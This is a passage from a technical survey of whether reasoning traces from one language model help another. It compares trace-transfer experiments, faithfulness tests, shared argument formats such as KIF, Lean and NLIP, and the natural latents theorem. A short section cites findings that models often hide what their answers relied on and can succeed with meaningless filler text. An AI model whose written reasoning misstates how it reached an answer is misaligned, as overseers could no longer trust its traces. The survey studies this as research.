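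OpenThinker-7B scored 0.24 with its own trace and 0.44 with GPT-OSS-20B's. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.43 to 0.24 when given the trace of the 1.5-billion-weight Nemotron, although it scored 0.45 with no trace. With 100 questions, each figure has a standard error of up to 5 points, so these changes of about 20 points are much more informative than the small differences elsewhere in the table.

The five models had accuracies between 0.14 and 0.43 with their own traces, but after reading OpenThinker-7B's traces they all scored between 0.21 and 0.26, close to OpenThinker's own 0.24. The stronger models did not correct most of OpenThinker's mistakes, even though they could have answered many of the questions without being given a trace.

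The effect of removing the stated answers depended on the receiving model. Nemotron scored 0.39 with GPT-OSS-20B's full traces and 0.26 without the sentences that stated the answer. OpenThinker scored 0.40 with the full traces and 0.44 without those sentences, so it probably used something else in the text.

*Model Lakes for Cross-Model Understanding* (Pal, 2026) takes the agreement on wrong answers as a sign that traces capture "transferable reasoning structure". The agreement is good evidence that the receivers used the text, because different models are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number by chance. But a receiver could arrive at that number by copying one value that the sender misread from the patient's note and then finishing the calculation correctly. It would then have used one of the sender's steps, but not necessarily followed the reason for it.

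Training a model can also make the models that read its traces more consistent without making them more accurate. Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model further with rewards for correct medical calculations. Its own accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.18. The consistency of the five other models when they read its traces rose from 0.11 to 0.39, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.30 to 0.29). The same training on a small Llama model improved both accuracy and consistency.

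People seem to prefer traces that produce agreement. Fifteen researchers in computer science and healthcare rated how clear traces were and how easy they were to follow, and their ratings tracked consistency more closely than accuracy. The study compared only four ways of producing a trace, too few for a firm conclusion. Traces that are clearer to people also may not be more useful to models. The raters found DAPO-32B's traces much clearer than GPT-OSS-20B's, but both sets helped other models about equally.

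### When the answer appears in the trace

A trace may leave the receiver very little work even after the sentences that state the answer are removed. One of the medical questions asks for the corrected QT interval, which is measured from a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Bazett's formula divides the QT interval by the square root of the time between heartbeats in seconds. For an interval of 400 milliseconds and 0.64 seconds between beats, the answer is 400/0.8, or 500. A trace that ends with "divide 400 by 0.8" doesn't state the answer, but the receiver only has to do one division.

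Cheng and colleagues dealt with this by tracking when the answer became available. They paired three senders with four weaker receivers and tested all twelve pairs on each of three benchmarks. They divided every trace into ten parts and gave the receiver the first part, then the first two, and so on up to the complete trace. Each time, they recorded a forced answer and an answer after continued reasoning.

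Receivers given complete traces scored almost the same as the senders. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the smallest receiver solved 16 percent of the problems alone, while the senders solved 70 to 84 percent. With complete traces, the receivers came within an average of 0.17 percentage points of the senders. The gap was 0.46 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 3.63 points on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. These scores alone do not show that the receivers had learned to reason like the senders.

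The partial traces suggest otherwise for AIME. When Cheng and colleagues forced the receivers to answer, 94.5 percent of first correct answers came only after the correct number had appeared in the trace, so most of the apparent transfer of reasoning was the receivers finding that number in the text. But when the receivers could continue reasoning, 88.1 percent of first correct answers came before the number had appeared.

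One of the AIME problems shows why continuing makes such a difference. It asks how many triples of non-negative whole numbers satisfy $a+b+c=300$ and

$$a^2b+a^2c+b^2a+b^2c+c^2a+c^2b=6{,}000{,}000.$$

GPT-OSS-20B's trace rewrote the left side as $(a+b+c)(ab+bc+ca)-3abc$. It then substituted 300 for the sum and divided by three to get

$$100(ab+bc+ca)-abc=2{,}000{,}000.$$

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had failed without help, solved the problem after reading this far. The answer isn't in the text, and reaching it takes several more steps. For example, expanding the product $(100-a)(100-b)(100-c)$ gives

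$$1{,}000{,}000-10{,}000(a+b+c)+100(ab+bc+ca)-abc,$$

which is $1{,}000{,}000-3{,}000{,}000+2{,}000{,}000=0$. At least one of the three numbers must therefore be 100. If $a$ is 100, then $b$ and $c$ sum to 200, which they can do in 201 ways. The same holds for $b$ and $c$, making 603 triples, but this counts the triple (100, 100, 100) three times. The correct number is 601.

The 88.1 percent figure probably overstates how often a partial trace helped. It may include problems that the receiver could have solved alone, and a receiver with many chances at the same problem will sometimes get an early answer right by luck. The check for AIME answers looked for the correct number anywhere in the trace, so a number that appeared by accident in an earlier calculation would count as the answer. This would overstate the share of forced answers after that point and understate the share of continued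 answers before it.

A stricter analysis avoids the first problem. Cheng and colleagues collected 494 cases in which a receiver failed an AIME problem without a trace, then first solved it after reading a partial trace that didn't yet contain the answer. A language model classed 235 of these traces as mainly offering an approach, such as a useful way to set up the equations, 234 as containing intermediate results like the equation above, and 25 as mixed or unclear. Cheng and colleagues agreed with the labels in 42 of the 50 cases they checked, so the even split is approximate, but it suggests that both kinds of help can carry over to another model.

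The MMLU-Pro results reflected more of the receivers' own knowledge. When receivers were forced to answer, 64.4 percent of first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer. The receivers' scores already differed without a trace, and their ranking stayed roughly the same as the trace grew. A receiver that picks the right option after a tenth of the trace may have been able to answer without it, or may have guessed from the ten options. The same problem affects other questions that depend on knowledge, like the one about the lighthouse.

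ZebraLogic falls between the two. Its puzzles ask for details such as which person lives in which house and what they own, so the solution appears in a trace piece by piece. With forced answers, 40.1 percent of first correct answers came before the complete solution had appeared, but by then the receivers had seen an average of 82.8 percent of its components. With continued reasoning, 77.1 percent of first correct answers came before the complete solution, after an average of 37.7 percent of the components. Receivers that could continue the reasoning thus filled in much more of the solution themselves.

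Cheng and colleagues also tried using agreement between receivers to decide when the sender could stop. When two receivers answered AIME problems directly and the sender stopped as soon as they agreed, accuracy was 27 points below the sender's own. When four receivers had to give the same answer after two successive portions of the trace, accuracy was 1.5 points above the sender's own, and the sender needed only 82 percent of its trace. But in 91.7 percent of these cases the receivers had already read the answer in the trace, so their agreement provided little independent support for it.

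### Continuing unfinished reasoning

A partial trace can also lower the receiver's accuracy. In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had two models solve 5,000 mathematics problems and cut their solutions at three points. They placed the cuts according to the log probability the sender had assigned to its own words, so the 25 percent cut came where the words so far accounted for a quarter of the solution's total. Two smaller models then continued from each cut. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

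| Sender | Receiver | Sender alone | Receiver alone | From 25% | From 50% | From 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-1B | 68.1 | 36.3 | 41.8 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1 | 47.8 | 43.6 | 53.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-3-1B | 60.8 | 36.3 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.8 | 47.8 | 42.2 | 46.3 | 50.1 |

No combination did as well as the sender alone. Llama-3.1-8B also did worse when given the first quarter of either sender's solution than with no help, and it still did slightly worse when given the first half of the 70-billion-parameter Llama's solution.

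Lu and colleagues conclude that models continue reasoning better within their own family, but their results don't clearly support this. At the last cut, Gemma-3-1B gained 5.7 points from the large Llama's solutions, while the smaller Llama gained 2.3. Gemma-3-1B was the weaker receiver and gained more from both senders at every cut, so its low starting point may matter more than family. The experiment also didn't test models continuing their own interrupted solutions. Lu and colleagues put the partial solution in the user's message, after the question, and this format may itself have lowered accuracy.

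Problems beyond the receiver's ability are a harder test of whether it can use another model's reasoning. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) tested ten models on problems that each had solved at most once in eight tries. The models were given 20 to 80 percent of a stronger model's trace and continued freely from there. On the mathematics problems that were too hard for all ten, no model solved more than 9.2 percent. On problems chosen for each model separately, the best result was 35.0 percent. Success rates were higher for programming, but most of the partial traces already contained the answer.

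Problem difficulty may explain why these results differ from the success of continued reasoning on AIME. Cheng and colleagues included problems near the limit of the receivers' abilities, while Li and Goyal selected problems well beyond it. A partial trace may help a receiver avoid a wrong start or skip a long derivation without enabling it to perform steps beyond its ability.

Li and Goyal also found no advantage for receivers that had learned from the sender's output. Qwen3-1.7B gained no more from the reasoning of Qwen3-235B, one of its teachers, than from other models' reasoning. If this holds more widely, similar training text won't by itself make one model's unfinished reasoning easier for another to use.

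A second test inserted irrelevant reasoning into a problem that the model could normally solve. The reasoning came from the model's own solution to a different problem, so an unfamiliar style couldn't explain a failure. On mathematics problems that all 15 models could solve reliably, they recovered 74.9 percent of the time on average. AM-Thinking-32B, which had the highest mathematics scores, recovered only 33.4 percent of the time, whereas the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4 percent of the time. A receiving model's scores on ordinary tests are therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist bad reasoning.

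An accurate sender does not necessarily write useful traces. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected traces from 12 models and gave growing portions of them to two small receivers, which could add some reasoning of their own. They used only problems that every sender had solved, and ranked the senders by the receivers' average accuracy across all portions. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate sender, came eleventh, while OpenReasoning-32B, which was eighth in accuracy, came second. Overall, a sender's accuracy had a weak negative correlation with the usefulness of its traces (−0.39), though the fairly accurate Kimi-K2-Thinking came first.

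One possible reason is that training rewards a sender for correct answers, whether or not a weaker model could follow its steps. A strong sender can omit steps that a small receiver needs. Length didn't fully explain the ranking, which changed little when Roytburg and colleagues left out the portions in which the answer had already appeared, or when they analyzed each receiver separately. This suggests that usefulness depends partly on the text itself, not only on how well a particular sender and receiver match.

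GPT-OSS-20B's traces did well in the medical experiment but ranked ninth in the one by Roytburg and colleagues. The medical experiment used complete traces with the stated answers removed, whereas Roytburg and colleagues averaged over incomplete traces. A short trace can be useful once it is finished even if its first half helps little.

### Traces in another language

A trace can also be less useful if it isn't in the language of the question. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and made it reason in the language of each question. They then swapped the traces between languages and had the model answer directly. The same model produced and received the traces, so differences in weights didn't affect the results.

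The model's accuracy on the Chinese questions fell from nearly 0.9 to 0.40 with traces in Telugu, while its accuracy on the Telugu questions rose from below 0.3 to 0.87 with traces in Chinese. The model evidently wrote much better reasoning in Chinese than in Telugu, and it could use the Chinese reasoning to answer questions in Telugu.

The language of the question affected accuracy even when the trace was the same. With Swahili traces, accuracy was 0.26 on the Swahili questions and 0.33 on the English ones. Translating Swahili or Telugu traces into English also usually made them more useful, although it added no new reasoning. A receiver might therefore fail to use a trace only because of the language of the trace or the question, just as some models failed to retrieve facts when a question used a different script.

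Zhao and colleagues also measured consistency between languages, but defined it differently from Pal and colleagues. Let $C$ be the set of questions in one language that the model answers correctly with the original traces, and $C'$ the set that it answers correctly with traces from another language. Their measure is

$$\frac{|C\cap C'|}{|C\cup C'|}.$$

The measure counts only correct answers, so it does not rise when two sets of traces lead to the same mistakes. It was higher for related languages, such as English and German, than for distant ones, such as Bengali and French. Zhao and colleagues left the stated answers in the traces, so the model may often have needed only to find the final number.

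### What a useful trace shows about the sender

A trace is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that led the sender to its answer. Its usefulness, however, depends on the text and the receiver. A trace can be useful without being faithful, so none of the experiments with different receivers can establish how the sender reached its answer.

To test faithfulness, Zhao and colleagues changed a model's own trace and checked whether its answer changed. When they altered a number in the last sentence, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell by 57 points in German but only 16 in English. The model gave the altered number as its answer in 43 percent of the German cases and 12 percent of the English ones.

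They interpret a larger drop as a sign of greater faithfulness. But a model that copies a false number from its last sentence may not be using any of the steps before it. The coin experiments provide better evidence. Qwen3.8-27B made the miscounts itself and its answers nearly always followed them, so it probably used the written count to reach those answers.

Removing text can also mislead. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the last third of Qwen3-32B's traces, its accuracy in English fell by 76 points, but when they put a false number in the last sentence, the model gave that number in only 2 percent of cases. They suspect that Qwen3 had seen the problems in training, but a memorized answer should also have survived the deletion. The model may instead have found the correct number elsewhere in the last third.

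Other traces omit what the answer depended on. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), cited on the project page of Pal and colleagues, found that models often revealed what they had relied on less than 20 percent of the time. Written text can also help a sender without meaning anything to a reader. Pal and colleagues mention models that succeeded with invalid intermediate text, and others that researchers had trained to use meaningless filler. Roytburg and colleagues point out that developers of proprietary models often provide only a summary of the trace. Such a summary may help a receiver, but it isn't the text that the sender used.

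Suppose the sender gives the closure a probability of 0.8 because of the travel article, but its trace cites the beacon instead. The receiver, which learned from naval records that the beacon existed, reads the trace and raises its own probability from 0.5 to 0.8. It now has a reasonable argument for the claim, and the trace would pass every test in the first table. But the two models share only the conclusion and the written argument. If the travel writer admitted to inventing the date, the sender should become much less confident, while the receiver would have no reason to change its probability.

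One can therefore claim that text was transferred if a trace changes the receiver's answers more than a second trace from the receiver itself would. To claim that the receiver used the reasoning in the text, one must also show that it solves problems it failed alone, that it does so before the answer appears in the trace, and that it responds to changes in the steps. For example, an experimenter could change the 0.8 in the medical calculation to 1.0 and remove everything after it. A receiver that uses this step should now answer 400 instead of 500.

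Testing whether the sender's own reasoning was transferred requires the same experiment on the sender. If the sender also answers 400 when it continues from the altered trace, its answer can depend on that step, and both models use the step in the same way. If it still answers 500, it may have reached that answer without using that step, or it may have corrected the mistake. To tell which, the experimenter could let the sender write more steps and check them for a correction, although a model can also correct a mistake without writing anything down. Neither Pal and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues altered individual steps in this way, so their results support claims about what receivers can do with a text, but not about how the senders produced their answers.

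## Choosing a common format for reasoning

When a sender writes its reasoning in ordinary English, the receiver has to work out which sentences are premises, what each of them supports and what the words mean. A developer could instead require both models to use a common format. The format could specify the notation, the inferences a writer may draw, what the terms refer to and what support each premise needs. Models trained on different text can easily learn the same notation, but they may still use a term differently or accept different premises.

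### One argument in three forms

The sender's case for the lighthouse closure fits in one sentence: the navy put an automatic beacon on the neighbouring island in 1947 and the keepers left the next year, so the light was out of service before 1950. This sentence leaves unclear whether the beacon is itself evidence for the closure, because ships no longer needed the lighthouse, or only explains why the keepers left. It also gives no reason to count a lighthouse without keepers as out of service.

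An argument graph breaks the sentence into separate statements and shows how they are connected. The established notation for such graphs is the Argument Interchange Format (AIF), which Chesñevar, McGinnis and colleagues (2006) introduced in *Towards an argument interchange format* as a starting point for discussion. Chesñevar and colleagues thought that the lack of a shared notation was a major barrier to practical argumentation systems. In AIF, *information nodes* contain statements, and *scheme nodes* show how the statements bear on each other. A scheme node can apply a rule of inference, mark a conflict or express a preference. This is one way to draw the argument about the lighthouse, with an objection added:

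| Node | Type | Content | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information | The navy put an automatic beacon on the neighbouring island in 1947 | 2 |
| 2 | Inference | From cause to effect | 3 |
| 3 | Information | The keepers left in 1948 | 4 |
| 4 | Inference | From a sign to what it indicates | 5 |
| 5 | Information | The light was out of service before 1950 | – |
| 6 | Information | An automatic lamp burned in the lighthouse until 1955 | 7 |
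| 7 | Conflict | Incompatible statements | 5 |

Another person might connect the beacon directly to the closure, and AIF allows both graphs. The inference nodes show what kind of step to check, but not whether the step is good. The statements are still in English, so node 7 belongs in the graph only if "out of service" means the light went dark.

A formal proof removes more of this freedom. The following proof is in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check:

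```
theorem closure (Light : Type) (island : Light)
    (KeepersLeft OutBefore : Light → Nat → Prop)
    (h1 : KeepersLeft island 1948)
    (h2 : ∀ (x : Light) (y z : Nat),
            KeepersLeft x y → y < z → OutBefore x z) :
    OutBefore island 1950 :=
  h2 island 1948 1950 h1 (by decide)
```

Premise `h1` is that the keepers left the island's lighthouse in 1948. Premise `h2` is that if a lighthouse's keepers left in one year, it was out of service before any later year. The last line applies `h2` to this lighthouse, and `by decide` makes Lean check by calculation that 1948 is less than 1950.

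`h2` doesn't appear in the prose, but the proof doesn't work without it. The proof leaves out the beacon because the conclusion follows without it. If "out of service" means dark, `h2` is false, since some lighthouses had automatic lamps, but Lean still accepts the proof. Lean would also accept it if someone replaced `KeepersLeft` with `PaintedRed` throughout, because the program doesn't connect these names to anything in the world.

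| | Prose | Argument graph | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notation | The reader finds the premises and the conclusion | The format marks them | The format fixes every symbol |
| Inferences | The reader judges each step | The format names the kind of step, and the reader judges it | A program checks each step |
| What the terms refer to | The reader interprets the words | The reader interprets the words | The reader connects each name to the world |
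| Support for the premises | The writer may mention it | The writer can add it as further nodes | The proof assumes the premises |

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Unlike prose or an argument graph, a proof that Lean accepts guarantees that the conclusion follows from the premises, unless Lean's proof checker has a bug. The receiver's developer can run the checker too, without needing to know anything about the sender's training data, honesty or ability.

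However, the guarantee doesn't extend to the truth of the premises, or to whether the formal statement expresses what the user wanted to know. It also gives the conclusion no probability of its own. If the conclusion $C$ follows from premises $A_1,\dots,A_n$, then $C$ can be false only if at least one premise is false, so

$$P(C) \ge 1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-P(A_i)\bigr).$$

Suppose the sender gives each of the two premises a probability of 0.9. To be consistent, it must give the closure at least 0.8. A receiver that was trained on text about many automatic lamps might give `h2` only 0.3, even if `h2` applied to this island alone. For this receiver, the proof only requires a probability of at least 0.2 for the closure, and sets no upper limit. The two models could accept every step of the proof and still have very different beliefs about the lighthouse.

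The more premises a proof uses, the more certain each one must be. With ten premises, each would need a probability of 0.98 to guarantee the conclusion a probability of at least 0.8. In mathematics, the premises are usually axioms and definitions that both sides accept, which is why formal proofs work well there.

### Knowledge Interchange Format

In the early 1990s, researchers on a project funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, were trying to create a common language for computer programs. One result was the Knowledge Interchange Format (KIF), a notation for predicate logic, which can express claims such as "every lighthouse without keepers is out of service". Genesereth and Fikes (1992) define KIF in *Knowledge Interchange Format Version 3.0 Reference Manual*.

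Genesereth and Fikes compare KIF to PostScript, a language that many different programs use to describe pages to printers. A program can reason in its own format and translate its knowledge into KIF before sending it. The receiving program can then convert the KIF into its own format. Translating directly between every pair of $n$ systems, in both directions, requires $n(n-1)$ converters, but a common format requires only $2n$. Ten systems would need 20 converters instead of 90.

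KIF fixes the meaning of logical words, numbers and some other basic terms, so what follows from a set of sentences doesn't depend on which program reads them. But users choose what all the other terms mean, and even which objects they assume to exist. Genesereth and Fikes call the language "conceptually promiscuous" for this reason. A receiver could parse `(out-of-service island 1948)` correctly but take `out-of-service` to mean that the keepers had left, when the sender meant something else.

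The idea had critics from the start. In *Knowledge Interchange Format*, Ginsberg (1991) raised philosophical arguments against such a standard and proposed experiments to explore whether it would be practical. His own alternative was based on first-order logic, according to *Semantics for Interoperable Systems*, so he was not objecting to logic itself. In 2001, a participant in a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list recommended a newer format because it would reduce the number of converters. Another participant replied, in *RE: DAML+OIL (March 2001) released*, that KIF had had the same purpose and hadn't worked. This is only one participant's opinion, but it shows that the prospect of fewer converters had not convinced some people who knew the field.

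### Defining messages by beliefs or by commitments

The same DARPA project produced the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), which labels each message with its purpose. For example, a `tell` message passes on a fact, while other types are for questions or requests for regular updates. The content of a message can be in another language, such as KIF.

Several incompatible dialects of KQML emerged. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) later proposed a standard agent language, FIPA-ACL, that defines each kind of message more precisely in terms of the agents' beliefs and intentions. Roughly, an agent may *inform* another of a claim only if it believes the claim and doesn't think the other agent already believes it.

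In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Munindar Singh objects that there is no uniform way to determine what independently built agents believe or intend, so a tester can't check whether an agent follows the standard. A weather program might report rain without having any component that clearly counts as a belief about rain. The rule against telling another agent something it already believes can also exclude useful messages, such as repeating an agreed price to close a deal.

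This objection is even stronger for language models, since philosophers disagree about whether these models have beliefs. If the sender has no belief about the lighthouse, its message breaks FIPA's rule no matter how good the evidence is.

Singh proposes defining messages by their social effects instead. When the sender informs the receiver that the light closed before 1950, it could take on a public commitment to that claim. An observer could then check whether the sender later contradicts itself or fails to give a source when the rules require one. As in Brandom's account of communication, the receiver can track the sender's commitments without first learning what the sender privately believes. It can also count how many of the sender's claims turn out to be true. *A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language* accepts that observers can verify commitments, but points out that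 researchers had not yet formalized or understood them well enough.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective*, note that KQML and FIPA-ACL also lacked a way to find agents across the internet and verify their identity. Even a precisely defined message is of little use if the receiver can't tell who sent it. Both languages remained largely research prototypes.

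### Agent protocols

Current protocols do more to solve these practical problems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives models a standard way to use tools and data sources. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets an agent publish a card describing what it can do and how to contact it, so other agents can give it tasks. Neither requires agents to use a common form of argument.

The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), which Ecma International standardized in December 2025, takes almost the opposite approach to KIF. In *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents*, Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues (2026) describe messages that are normally in natural language, which an AI model at each end can translate into whatever form its system uses. Each message has a content field, a format field and a subformat field. In the lighthouse example, these might contain the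 sentence about the beacon, "text" and "English". The sender can also add a message type and attach further labelled messages.

Xing and colleagues argue that fixed data structures are too brittle, because a change on one side can break communication with the other. But their approach leaves each system to interpret messages on its own, and they warn that systems may lose context or misread specialized terms. To reduce these risks, a sender can attach structured data, information about where a claim came from, or references to a shared vocabulary. NLIP itself prescribes no vocabulary or method of reasoning.

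The published comparison of NLIP with A2A measured the time needed to coordinate three customer-support agents, excluding the time the language models took to respond. NLIP was about 4 to 10 times as fast as one implementation of A2A, depending on the computer. The comparison didn't test how well either protocol preserves the meaning of messages.

### Recording how well a claim is supported

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format that records the structure of an argument, as AIF does, and also an evaluation of it. The evaluation includes a verdict, the tests the argument failed and the evidence that is still missing. Separate fields hold the claim, its type, the premises, the objections and the *warrants*, the often unstated rules that connect evidence to a conclusion.

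In the lighthouse record, the warrant would be that a lighthouse without keepers is out of service. The sender never wrote this, so the record would label it as reconstructed by the evaluator. Without that label, the receiver might infer that the sender had accounted for automatic lamps. The verdict could be to defer the claim until someone finds out whether the lamp was still burning in 1950.

The right test for a claim depends on its type. A deductive step can go to a proof checker such as Lean, while a causal claim needs assumptions about what would happen if someone intervened. The record also states which versions of the schema and evaluation policy its writer used, and a receiver should reject any version it can't read. The verdict covers only how well the claim is supported, so a receiver deciding where to send a ship may refuse to act on a claim that another would accept for a travel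 guide.

Chang and Chang present their two worked examples as illustrations and haven't yet tested whether TRACE records lead to better decisions. The scores measure whether a record complies with a declared policy, but that policy may be poor. A single call to a language model can also produce a valid record, and the model could fill in every field after settling on its answer, so a valid record may not faithfully describe the model's reasoning.

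They argue that language models don't reason reliably, but their own procedure for writing records uses these models in several stages. They reply that separate fields make each output easier to check, and that developers must measure how reliable each stage is. This is a reasonable answer, but whether it works depends on measurements that don't exist yet.

TRACE is one of many formats. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works in *From Agent Traces to Trust* and concluded that the traces of language-model agents still have no unified format. Few formats cover reasoning steps, retrieved documents, tool calls, memory, messages and claims together. Existing standards can record some of this history. PROV-DM, from the World Wide Web Consortium, can describe which activity produced a document, and OpenTelemetry can record the steps of a program that runs across several computers. But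 a developer still has to connect this history to the evidence for each claim.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish evidence that supports a claim from events that merely influenced it. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause a decision without justifying it. Similarly, a complete log might show that the sender read the travel article before answering, but not that the article was right or even that it mentioned the closing date.

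Even with a common format, two annotators could reasonably draw different graphs of the same run. They might disagree about whether to include a document the model read but didn't need. The review covers only works found by following citations from fifteen starting points, so it may have missed some formats.

### When concepts can be translated

Two models can use the same format and still lack matching concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that a translation between concepts must exist under certain conditions. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who follow the rules of probability and make predictions about the same two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent chooses its own hidden variable, or *latent*, to explain the observables, such as the temperature of a gas or whether a lighthouse was working.

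Let Alice's latent be $\Lambda^A$ and Bob's be $\Lambda^B$. Alice wants a guarantee that hers is a function of his, so that the value of Bob's latent always determines the value of hers. The theorem uses three conditions:

- **Agreement on observables.** Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- **Mediation.** Each agent's latent explains the whole connection between the observables. Once its value is known, learning $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$:

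$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

- **Redundancy.** Either observable is enough to determine Alice's latent, so $\Lambda^A=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell show that, under the first two conditions, Alice's guarantee holds for every latent Bob might choose if and only if her latent is natural.

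To see why a natural latent is enough, we can fix a value of Bob's latent. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are then independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But redundancy makes these two quantities always equal, and agreement on observables makes them always equal for Bob as well. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Alice's latent must have just one possible value for each value of Bob's.

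Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob might use $X_1$ as his latent. Once he knows $X_1$, learning it again can't tell him more about $X_2$, so this choice satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also have chosen $X_2$, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_2$ too.

### Shared facts, errors and copies

Suppose $Z$ is 1 if the lamp went out before 1950 and 0 if it didn't, and that both are equally likely. Two newspapers report $Z$ correctly. Each also reports an unrelated fact, $N_1$ or $N_2$, such as whether it rained in its own town. The observables are

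$$X_1=(Z,N_1), \qquad X_2=(Z,N_2).$$

If $Z$, $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent, then $Z$ is a natural latent, because it can be determined from either newspaper and the newspapers are independent given $Z$. Bob might use $(Z,N_1)$ as his latent, which includes irrelevant weather, but Alice can still recover $Z$ from it. The reverse translation fails because $Z$ doesn't determine whether it rained. The theorem guarantees a translation in both directions only if both agents use natural latents.

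Now suppose that each newspaper independently gets $Z$ wrong 10 percent of the time. Mediation still holds, but one newspaper no longer determines $Z$. The remaining uncertainty, or *entropy*, is

$$H(Z\mid X_1)=-0.1\log_2 0.1-0.9\log_2 0.9\approx 0.47\text{ bits}.$$

Before reading anything, Alice had one bit of uncertainty about $Z$. If Bob uses the first newspaper's report as his latent, 0.47 bits of that uncertainty remain, and the exact guarantee fails.

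Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. If mediation is exact and each observable leaves at most $\varepsilon$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most $2\varepsilon$ bits. With one unreliable report on each side, this limit is 0.94 bits, which is almost no help. If each side had five reports with independent errors, $\varepsilon$ would fall to about 0.04 and the limit to about 0.09.

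They give a similar example in which someone tosses a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, then a thousand times more. The second batch usually reveals which side was more common in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. It follows that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common. Most of this uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins, because the two batches can easily have different majorities.

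More reports help only if their errors are independent. Five copies of the same report would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp. If both newspapers took their date from the same travel article, they both repeat any mistake in it, so even someone who knows $Z$ can learn something about one newspaper from the other. The natural latent is then what the article claimed, so Alice and Bob are guaranteed to be able to translate "the article gives a date before 1950", but not "the lamp went out before 1950".

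### Whether one format could serve every model

The strongest claim for a common format is that any two models could use it to exchange reasoning without losing anything important. This is plausible because predicate logic is very expressive, and models can often use plain-text reasoning from other model families. Wentworth and Lorell also point to signs that different minds arrive at similar concepts. For instance, babies learn a new word from only a few examples, which suggests that they have already picked out what it might refer to.

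But as KIF shows, a shared language can express a claim without ensuring that its users mean the same thing by it. The natural latents theorem can guarantee this only if its conditions hold. The first condition is agreement on observables, which models trained on different text may not meet.

This condition requires more than giving the same answer to one question. Recall the two ideal observers who had seen one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty. Both give the next toss a 0.5 probability of heads. For heads on each of the next two tosses, however, their probabilities are

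$$\frac{2}{4}\cdot\frac{3}{5}=0.30 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{21}{42}\cdot\frac{22}{43}\approx 0.26.$$

They disagree about the pair of tosses because their beliefs have different weights. Similarly, two models that both give the lighthouse closure a probability of 0.8 could give different probabilities that a newspaper and a harbour log would both confirm it. An experimenter who wants to apply the theorem should ask the models about such combinations too.

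One model's concept can also correspond to two concepts in a model trained on different text. Suppose that in the sender's training text, lighthouse lamps always went dark when the keepers left. The sender could then infer whether a lighthouse was out of service from either staff records or ships' logs, and "out of service" might be a natural latent for it. The receiver's training text describes automatic lamps, so the receiver predicts that the records and logs will sometimes disagree. It has separate concepts for "unmanned" and "dark", and the sender's "out of service" could correspond to either. No notation can settle which one the sender's term refers to, because nothing in the sender's training text distinguished them.

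The models can avoid this problem by limiting what they discuss. The theorem allows Alice and Bob to disagree about other observables, so the models could use the term only for periods before automatic lamps, if their predictions match for those periods. They could also replace the term with a question about an observation, such as whether ships saw the light in 1953.

For the theorem to apply to language models, they would also have to divide the evidence into the same two observables, and each would need a latent that explains the connection between those observables. The models may not revise their probabilities as Alice and Bob do. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. A translated concept doesn't convey why the sender believes a claim or how much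 evidence the sender has for it.

If the conditions fail, two models may still be able to translate each other's concepts, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a universal format, but it makes the strong claim implausible for models with substantially different training data, because their users would have to check each time whether a shared term still referred to the same thing.

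A formal proof is the best common format for deductive steps from premises and definitions that both sides accept. A structured record works better for a claim like the lighthouse date. It could state the claim in plain words, give an observable test for each ambiguous term, mark any premise that the sender didn't state, and group sources that copied each other. A developer should still compare such records with plain traces before adopting them, since a receiver might do just as well with the original text.

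## Comparing and translating internal states

A developer can also pass the sender's internal states to the receiver without using a shared notation. But the two models may compute different amounts of numbers for the same text, and the tenth number in one has no particular connection to the tenth number in the other. Someone has to work out how the two sets of numbers are related before one model can use the other's states.

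### Comparing states of different sizes

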